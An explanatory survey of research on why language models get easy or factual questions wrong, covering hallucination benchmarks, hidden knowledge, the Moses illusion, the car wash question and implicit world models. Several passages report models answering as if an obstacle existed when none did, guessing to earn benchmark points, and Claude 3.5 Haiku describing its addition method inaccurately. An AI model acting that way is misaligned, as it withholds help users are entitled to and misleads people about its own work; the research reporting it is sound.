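Most factual benchmarks test what models can answer without a search engine. A standard one is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Some of its answers were wrong and some topics were overrepresented, so Google researchers reduced it to 1,000 corrected questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported error rates of 45.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on these questions, counting anything other than a correct answer as an error.

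These rates are weak evidence of how often models fail to recall ordinary facts. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that the question writers originally chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and later selected questions partly because three newer models got them wrong. If a test contained only questions that a particular model had got wrong, that model would score close to zero however many facts it could recall.

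*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released by Artificial Analysis in October 2026, also uses deliberately hard questions. They cover law, health, software and other professional fields, and Artificial Analysis dropped questions from the earlier version that most models had come to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 got the most right, 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong and given no full answer to the other 9%.

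Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because it can decline to answer.

How often a model declines to answer depends partly on the instructions. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions with no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then retested some models with a few added sentences saying that this was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a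 model had no answer, just as a person who says "I don't know" may have an answer in mind but not trust it.

None of these benchmarks measures the error rate on facts such as the capital of France. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) comes somewhat closer, since its questions reflect what users ask about and Wikipedia supports every answer. Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, mostly covers tasks such as counting objects in a picture. The top five models gave at least one correct answer in every family of questions on that test, so their failures did not come from a complete lack of ability.

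Measuring a very low error rate would take a large test with unusually few flaws. If a model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 1,000 common facts would therefore show only that the rate was below about 0.3%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take a perfect score on 3,000 questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key would make the result unreliable.

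### Why rare facts cause errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some factual errors result from the way developers first train a model. Their argument concerns *base models*, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not to follow instructions. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts.

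The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once.
2. Alan Turing devised an estimate for how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. About 20% of further statements about birthdays would therefore concern people whose birthday the text never gives.
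3. A base model imitates the text, so it names dates for these people about as readily as for others.
4. It has no information about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The model will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that appear once indicates how many facts are missing. Even if the model has memorized every fact that appears once, it would still make errors on the missing ones.

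If *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the floor is about 18%. With only 1,000 examples, the third term exceeds 100% and the formula sets no floor at all. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

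The floor doesn't apply to every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors entirely by replying "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ in the formula would be large because it wouldn't imitate the text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models keep guessing after further training because a guess might earn a point on most benchmarks, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

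For well-known facts, the floor is practically zero. A fact that appears thousands of times adds nothing to *s*, and Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get facts such as Einstein's birthday wrong. If a model gets a very common fact wrong, the reason is probably not that the fact was missing from its training text.

### Facts that a model stores but does not say

A model can contain information that hardly ever appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such *hidden knowledge* in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, who made a product, and which record label an artist was on. Each model answered every question 1,000 times.

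They then ranked the candidate answers in several ways. One used the probability that the model would produce each answer. In another, they asked the model whether a given answer was true. The third used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. They paired right answers with wrong ones and scored each method by the share of pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher.

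One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two right answers and four wrong ones made eight right-wrong pairs. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method that used only the model's outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking a model whether an answer was true also worked better than using the probability that it would produce the answer, much as people recognize more than they can recall.

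For 56% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the right answer to the list, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking of ten candidates would put the right one first a tenth of the time, but the lists were probably longer than that after 1,000 attempts. A probe might also succeed by detecting that the model's own guesses are bad, which takes less knowledge than identifying the right answer.

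Hidden knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list. These results don't settle whether a fact counts as known when a model practically never outputs it.

Calderon and colleagues studied larger models, whose internal activity outsiders can't inspect. They tested the models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *stored* if a model could usually complete the original passage, or answer a question placed directly after it. They counted it as *known* if the model could usually answer four questions without the passage. Two of these questions followed the order of the article, and two reversed it. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk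 club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

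The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and knowing. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If a model passed each of the four for 93% of facts, and the results were independent, it would pass all four for only 75%. The stricter standard can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 could answer the reverse questions for only 74% of the facts it stored, compared with 83% for the questions in the original order.

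Reverse questions were no harder than the others when the models could choose from four options. So the models had some link from the club to the band, but it was too weak to produce the band's name without the options. Earlier researchers had called this failure the *reversal curse* and often took it to mean that models learn a fact in only one direction.

Facts from little-read articles were also hard to recall, even though the models nearly always stored them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

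| | Most-read fifth of articles | Least-read fifth of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Even the first column doesn't give an error rate for well-known facts, because the researchers avoided facts that were easy to guess or that appeared in an article's opening sentences. A question could therefore concern a minor detail of a famous person's life.

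### How reasoning helps a model remember

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why writing out intermediate steps helps with a question that has no steps, like the one about Oasis. The first is that the model does more computation before it answers. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

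While reasoning, the model also generates related facts that help it recall the answer. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the resulting short list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right. But the model can get the related facts wrong too, and reasoning that contained a false statement was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

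Reasoning helps much less when a model hasn't stored the fact. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that leading models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored.

### How far the likeness to human memory goes

Calderon and colleagues compare these failures to tip-of-the-tongue states. People and models both have more trouble recalling facts they have encountered less often, recognize answers they can't produce, and do better after thinking of related things.

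People with a word on the tip of the tongue, however, know that something is missing. They usually say so, and can often give the first letter. Gemma gave no such sign when it assigned BMW a 76% probability. Its internal activity contained information favoring Volvo, but reading that information required a separate classifier. Models sometimes decline to answer, but Epoch AI found that changing the instructions can largely prevent this.

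People often recall a forgotten name hours later, after they have stopped trying. Waiting will not help a model that has failed to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts, because its parameters stay the same between conversations. Someone has to change the question, allow the model to reason, or train it further.

People and models may also differ in what they fail to retrieve. *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* describes one leading account, in which people get stuck because they can't retrieve the sounds of a word whose meaning they have in mind. A model that can't answer which band first played at the Boardwalk club can still write "Oasis" in answer to other questions, so its failure is in getting from the club to the band.

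## Easy questions that mislead people and models

People and models also get easy questions wrong when they have the fact or method they need, because something in the question suggests a different answer. In one experiment, 77% of students gave the wrong total when adding eight round numbers that total 4,100. In a February 2026 test, 42 of 53 language models advised someone who wanted to wash a car to walk to the car wash. These errors are largely systematic, so choosing the most common answer often doesn't correct them.

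### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, most people say two, though most of them know that in the Bible it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson introduced the question in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but participants still answered the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, averaged over four questions, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). The Conversation reports a rate of 80% for the Moses question.

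Some people might not know who built the Ark, so researchers ask them directly afterwards and discard the answers of those who don't know. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke University students missed the error in 41% of such questions, although they could later give the correct fact. Psychologists such as Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh call this *knowledge neglect*.

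Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 Americans 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question included an option saying that it could not be answered in that form. People fell for 54% of the faulty questions overall and 52% of those where they knew the relevant fact, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

The leading explanation is *partial matching*. A reader compares the question with what they remember and accepts it if enough fits. Animals, an ark and a biblical leader fit the story of Noah well, so the reader answers "two" without checking the name. Partial matching is usually sensible because people often misspeak, and it lets listeners understand them anyway.

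If this is right, people should notice the error more often when the wrong word fits less well or stands out more, and they do. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion disappeared when the question said that Nixon took the animals. In *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner (2002) tabulated two decades of such experiments. In one, people missed 9% of errors when the wrong word was emphasized and 34% when another word was emphasized. In another, people were asked on a questionnaire where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the question described a plane crash, and between 73% and 93% when it described a bicycle crash, presumably because people associate plane crashes with deaths.

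Many of Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants fell for the faulty questions even though they could always choose the option that the question had no answer. This suggests that they weren't just noticing the error and answering anyway out of politeness. Money helped only a little. Students fell for 48% of the faulty questions when no money was at stake, and 40% when they gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one.

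Expertise also reduces the illusion. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) studied whether people are better at catching errors in their own field, such as a passing reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars,

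*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10,

so *x* is 0.05 and the ball costs 5 cents. The problem comes from the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005 to measure whether people stop to question the first answer that comes to mind.

The usual explanation is that $1.10 splits neatly into a dollar and 10 cents. The answer comes quickly and seems right, so people don't check it, although checking takes a single addition. They subtract correctly but choose the wrong subtraction, which makes their error a mistake rather than a slip. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) notes that people can get such problems right when prompted to take a more formal approach.

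Psychologists have often described this as a failure of slow thinking to correct fast thinking. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) reviews experiments that only partly fit this account. Participants first answered under time pressure while remembering a pattern, then again with unlimited time. Those who got a problem right the second time had often got it right the first time too. When participants got a problem wrong, they tended to be less confident than they were about similar problems without a trap, as if they partly sensed the error.

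Beucler and colleagues found the same pattern for the Moses illusion. With unlimited time, 100 Americans got 92% of ordinary questions right but only 36% of faulty ones. Under time pressure, they got 20% of the faulty ones right.

### A sum that most people get wrong

In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, Giannouli (2013) showed 300 university students the numbers 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10, one at a time, and had them add the numbers without writing anything down. The running totals are 1,040, 2,040, 2,070, 3,070, 3,090, 4,090 and 4,100. Only 70 students got 4,100. The other 230 (77%) were wrong, and 184 of them (61% of all the students) answered 5,000.

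Giannouli attributes this to *perseveration*, the tendency to keep repeating a response after it has stopped being right. The thousands digit goes up repeatedly during the sum. At the last step, when 4,090 + 10 should change the hundreds digit, people raise the thousands digit again.

Seeing the numbers for longer did not reliably help. Of the students who saw each number for 15 seconds, 52% still answered 5,000, compared with 70% of those who saw each for one second. With 60 students in each group, differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Students with longer memory spans did no better, but those with a stronger background in mathematics did better.

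The experiment doesn't establish that repetition causes the error, because all five groups added the same numbers in the same order. The last step would be awkward even without the earlier ones because it involves a close carry, which also causes errors when language models add long numbers. Many students seem to have carried into the wrong column. Asking other students only for 4,090 + 10 would show how much of the error comes from the earlier steps.

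### Older traps and language models

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that early and small language models often answered "two" to the Moses question. But the question and its explanation appear widely online, so a model that answers correctly may only be repeating its training data. Researchers have therefore written new questions of the same kind, such as how many dwarves befriended Cinderella and on which mountain Noah received the Ten Commandments (*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, 2022).

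*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) also reworded problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. For example, if two cleaners take two hours to clean two rooms, how long do five cleaners take to clean five rooms? The right answer is two hours, though five is tempting. GPT-3-era models tended to give the tempting answers to these problems, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them.

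Familiarity with a puzzle can cause errors when the puzzle is changed. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems in which people work together and changed them so that the people walk together. Ten people walking together go no farther than five, so the number of people no longer affects the answer. Models did much worse on the changed problems, and in 52.8% of their errors they used the method for the original problem.

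False premises still mislead some recent models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question takes a claim for granted. On false claims, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was 73% accurate when the question assumed nothing and 16% accurate when it assumed the claim most strongly. With a medium amount of reasoning, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 30%. The accuracy of Qwen3 32B, also with reasoning, fell from 79% to 53%. Only the wording changed, so gaps in the models' knowledge can't explain these drops.

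*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls a confident error a *semantic illusion* if the model can correct it when the question is reworded without hints. The test uses up to 30 rewordings, so some errors may count as illusions only because the model made a lucky guess. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right each time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30 independent attempts.

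### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question that nearly every model seemed to get wrong spread on social media. The writer wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026) reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning.

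On a single attempt, 42 models said walk, typically because 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) were right in all ten runs. Across all models, exactly 20% of the 530 runs were right. A majority vote over each model's ten runs would not have helped, since only nine models said "drive" more than half the time.

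Perplexity's Sonar models correctly answered "drive" on the first attempt, but the reason they gave was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even though it mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash.

Opper also had a polling company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Wunderlich says this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by the results in the table it beats 46. The seven models that were right at least eight times did better than people, and GPT-5, with seven out of ten, did slightly worse. The exact ranking means little with only ten runs per model, because a model that is right 71.5% of the time would still have a 42% chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

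The human figure is also rough. People chose between two buttons, with no incentive to think and, in Wunderlich's words, "no time to think". Some probably pressed a button without reading the question. But careless answers are unlikely to explain all the errors, because 57% of people would have had to choose at random to produce a 28.5% error rate.

The wording may also have misled people, since the question doesn't say where the car is. Someone whose car was already at the car wash could sensibly walk there. This doesn't explain most of the models' errors, though, because their explanations usually relied on the distance, not the location of the car. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested the ambiguity more directly, with the car wash 100 meters away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong in all 20 attempts. The model still got 14 of 20 wrong when the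 prompt gave details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home.

Opper also has a commercial interest in these failures. Its article presents them as a reason to give models better context, which is one of the company's products. However, academic researchers have since found the same kind of failure in other models.

### How distance outweighs the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how seven open models weigh the distance against the purpose of the trip. They read off the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers before it wrote any reasoning, and calculated

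*s* = ln( P(walk) / P(drive) ),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did this for 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, for a trip to a car wash and a trip to a coffee shop.

For coffee, a sensible model would prefer walking at short distances and driving at long ones. For the car wash, it would prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the curve for the car wash had nearly the same shape as the curve for coffee, but was lower by a roughly constant amount:

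*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee) − *k*,

where *k* ranged from 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The models did respond to the goal, but only as one consideration to add to the distance. Suppose a model favors walking to a nearby coffee shop by 1,000 to 1 (an invented figure). If *k* is 2, it still favors walking to the car wash by about 135 to 1.

Six of the seven models favored walking in every phrasing of the standard question, with the car wash 100 meters away. They switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Even for coffee 10 meters away, it favored walking by only about 2.5 to 1. In Opper's test, where it had to give its reasoning, it was right in one run out of ten.

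Li and colleagues also hid parts of the question. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, while hiding the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. They treat this result as qualitative because the effect of the distance ranged from slightly larger than that of the goal to 38 times as large, depending on how they hid the words.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model could also pass the car wash test by always recommending the more cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the right answer. In one pair, the first question involves a couch too heavy to carry and the second involves a lamp. Similarly, someone going to a car wash can walk if the purpose is to buy a gift card. Ten models and a group of trained human raters chose between the two actions in each question.

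| | Chose the cautious action when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models in the first column but fourth on the difference, because it often answered as if there were an obstacle when there was none. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which most raters agreed.

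Questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When the obstacle was real, the ten models chose the right action on these questions 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% on the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time. When someone wanted new tires put on a car across the street, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

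Weaker misleading cues caused fewer errors, much as they do in the Moses illusion. In a separate set of questions, Li and colleagues wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, and the models' accuracy was 70%, 76% and 84%, respectively.

### Can a better prompt fix the error?

Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question correctly in 17 of 20 attempts when the prompt told it to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, compared with none without these instructions. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct attempts, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

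The order of the steps seems to matter. In Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 100 attempts right with the same short prompt. When the instructions were part of a long prompt that also told the model to lead with specifics, it got none of 20 right with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In one case it first answered "Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

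The older model also corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. That question practically gives the answer away, but the model needed no new information about car washes to answer correctly.

Jo did not include a version in which walking was right, so the better prompts might have worked partly by making the model more inclined to recommend driving. Li and colleagues tested that possibility with their pairs of questions, using three general instructions, such as listing the conditions the goal requires, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the difference between the two kinds of question, and by just 4 percentage points.

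### Tasks that can't work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a collection of 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but invite planning or calculation. For example, a person might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, refuel an electric car at a petrol station, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request surrounds the impossible task with numbers and details. A good reply points out the problem and doesn't carry on with the plan.

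The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. On the kind of trap closest to the car wash question, where something lacks a property that the task requires, GPT-5.5 did best with 52.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30.3%. The combined failure rate of the 12 models rose with the number of irrelevant figures in a request.

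These rates don't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote the rest to make the problem harder to notice. They also kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the results depend on far fewer than 1,145 separate ideas.

Models sometimes detected the problem but still carried out the request. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of cases and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, in 44%. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model gave a fully correct response more than 90% of the time.

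In most of these cases, then, the model had the knowledge it seemed to lack, but these were the cases where it was most likely to have it, because it had already mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on replies that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of the total for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 60% for some weaker models.

When Wu and colleagues instructed two models to check first whether a task was feasible, both did substantially better. But every request in SaliTrap has something wrong with it, so a model that had only become more likely to object to any request would also score higher.

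### Shared and separate traps

A wrong name or premise that fits its surroundings can mislead both people and models. The strength of the cue matters for both, and both often give the right fact when asked for it directly. The causes may differ, though. Partial matching is a theory about human memory, and Li and colleagues measured only how models' answers change with the question, not the computation that produces them.

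The car wash question also misleads both people and models, but in Opper's test a far larger share of the 53 models than of the 10,000 people got it wrong. Most of the people answered correctly, but most of the models did not. On Li and colleagues' broader set of questions, the best models did about as well as the human raters, who were trained and had more reason to take care.

The bat-and-ball problem now seems to mislead mainly people. The sum that comes to 4,100 probably does too, but a fair test would need new numbers because the puzzle is well known. A model can look back at all eight numbers in its prompt, while Giannouli's students had to keep a running total in their heads.

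Models are more prone than people to see an obstacle that isn't there. All ten models in Li and colleagues' study did this more often than the human raters, though the best models did so only slightly more often. Changed versions of famous puzzles may also mislead mainly models, since few people have memorized enough puzzles to mix them up. Wu and colleagues did not test people on SaliTrap, so it is unclear whether it misleads models more than people.

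## Whether a system that sometimes errs knows the answer

A wrong answer to an easy question is weak evidence that a person or a language model does not know the right one, since even people who understand addition sometimes get a sum wrong. The pattern of a system's errors and its ability to correct them are better evidence. With language models, researchers can also examine the computation behind an answer. In 2025 they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described when asked.

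### The argument from error

Critics who infer from a model's wrong sums that it does not understand addition rely on an argument like this:

1. Anyone who understands addition applies one rule to every sum, and so gets every sum right.
2. The model gets some sums wrong.
3. Therefore, the model does not understand addition.

Defenders of language models often reply that the first premise would also deny understanding to people. Players of the phone game got an estimated 3.6% of single-digit sums wrong, yet nearly all of them surely understood addition, so the premise must be false. It confuses competence with performance, since someone can know the rule for addition and still forget a carry.

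This reply refutes the argument, but it does not show that any model understands addition. A printed table of sums does not understand addition, but it would have the same error rate as the players if 3.6% of its entries were misprinted.

The critic can repair the first premise by weakening it to the claim that anyone who understands addition gets sums right unless something interferes. Human errors often fit this description, because they have familiar causes that leave the person's knowledge intact, such as retrieving a neighboring entry from the times table. The critic must then add that nothing interfered in the model, because it had no rule to interfere with. That may be true of some models, but we can't establish it from an error rate.

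Critics can also overrate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that this bias can distort comparisons between people and neural networks, because researchers examine the machine's score much more skeptically than the human score.

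### An incoherent map of Manhattan

A more careful argument relies on inconsistency rather than the error rate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave only a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The researchers tested whether the models had learned the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

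Nearly 100% of the turns that the models ranked most likely were legal. Vafa and colleagues point out that such a score can mean very little. Suppose two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether the models were consistent. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible. If they end at different intersections, some continuation should be possible for one and not for the other. The best model, trained on random routes, almost always passed the second test but passed the first in only half of the cases. Models trained on shortest routes did badly on both tests. When random detours replaced 1% of the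 turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to about two-thirds.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the best model's routes implied. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To test whether the model had the right map but made a few slips, they drew another map from correct routes with turns changed at random, at the same rate as the model's own errors. This map was much closer to the real one.

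Under Vafa and colleagues' formal definition, a model that makes even one illegal turn has not recovered the map. But they based their conclusions on graded scores and a comparison with random slips, so they did not argue that any error shows a lack of understanding. They also tested general-purpose language models on a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. Yet when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Vafa and colleagues did not give the puzzle to people, who might also be inconsistent.

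Their comparison with random slips rules out independent errors, but the model may still have had a good map and made errors that shared a cause. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found such a cause in the model trained on random routes. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The model also used this information. When they replaced the signal for one intersection with that for another, the model's next turn usually fitted the new location.

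The model erred because its signals for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs from the test where two routes end at the same place. The model had represented the right intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

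The model was therefore more like a driver with a good map who sometimes loses track of the car's location. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true location, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. But when detours were frequent, the share of successful rides rose only from 63% to 72%, so either losing track of the location doesn't explain all the failures or this remedy only partly corrects it.

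The reply does not cover all the models. In the two trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, so those models do seem to have incoherent maps. All the models were good at producing legal turns, and only examining their internal activity showed which had learned the map.

Other researchers have changed the test or the training. The consistency scores count a continuation as possible if the model gives each turn a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a threshold. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers produced a more accurate map of Manhattan when they were also trained to predict their own next internal state.

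### Removing the obstacles

Psychologists who study infants and animals face the same problem, since their subjects may know more than they can show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives two examples. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on something, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, which could be due to the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

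Firestone recommends treating machines the same way, by giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. His examples mostly concern image recognition, but the advice applies equally to arithmetic. To give people a language model's limitations, a researcher could ask them to multiply 127 by 82 without paper and to say the first digit of the answer before working out the rest.

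Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do. One is an extra demand in the test. To test whether small models were sensitive to grammar, researchers asked them which was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences.

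Another obstacle is too little computation, as when a model has to answer without writing any steps. The third is interference between two mechanisms in the same model. Researchers trained a small transformer to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. It developed a method that works for every sum, but for a while it still got new sums wrong because answers it had memorized earlier interfered. The critic's repaired argument assumes that a model's errors don't come from interference with a rule, but this model's did.

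Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between people and language models. In a study of sentences with several nested clauses, people seemed to do better than the models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to the assumption that a model lacks an ability whenever its method differs from ours. In their view, a model that adds by a general method is competent at addition even if no human uses that method. A model that relied on a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent, because it couldn't handle a sum that wasn't in the table.

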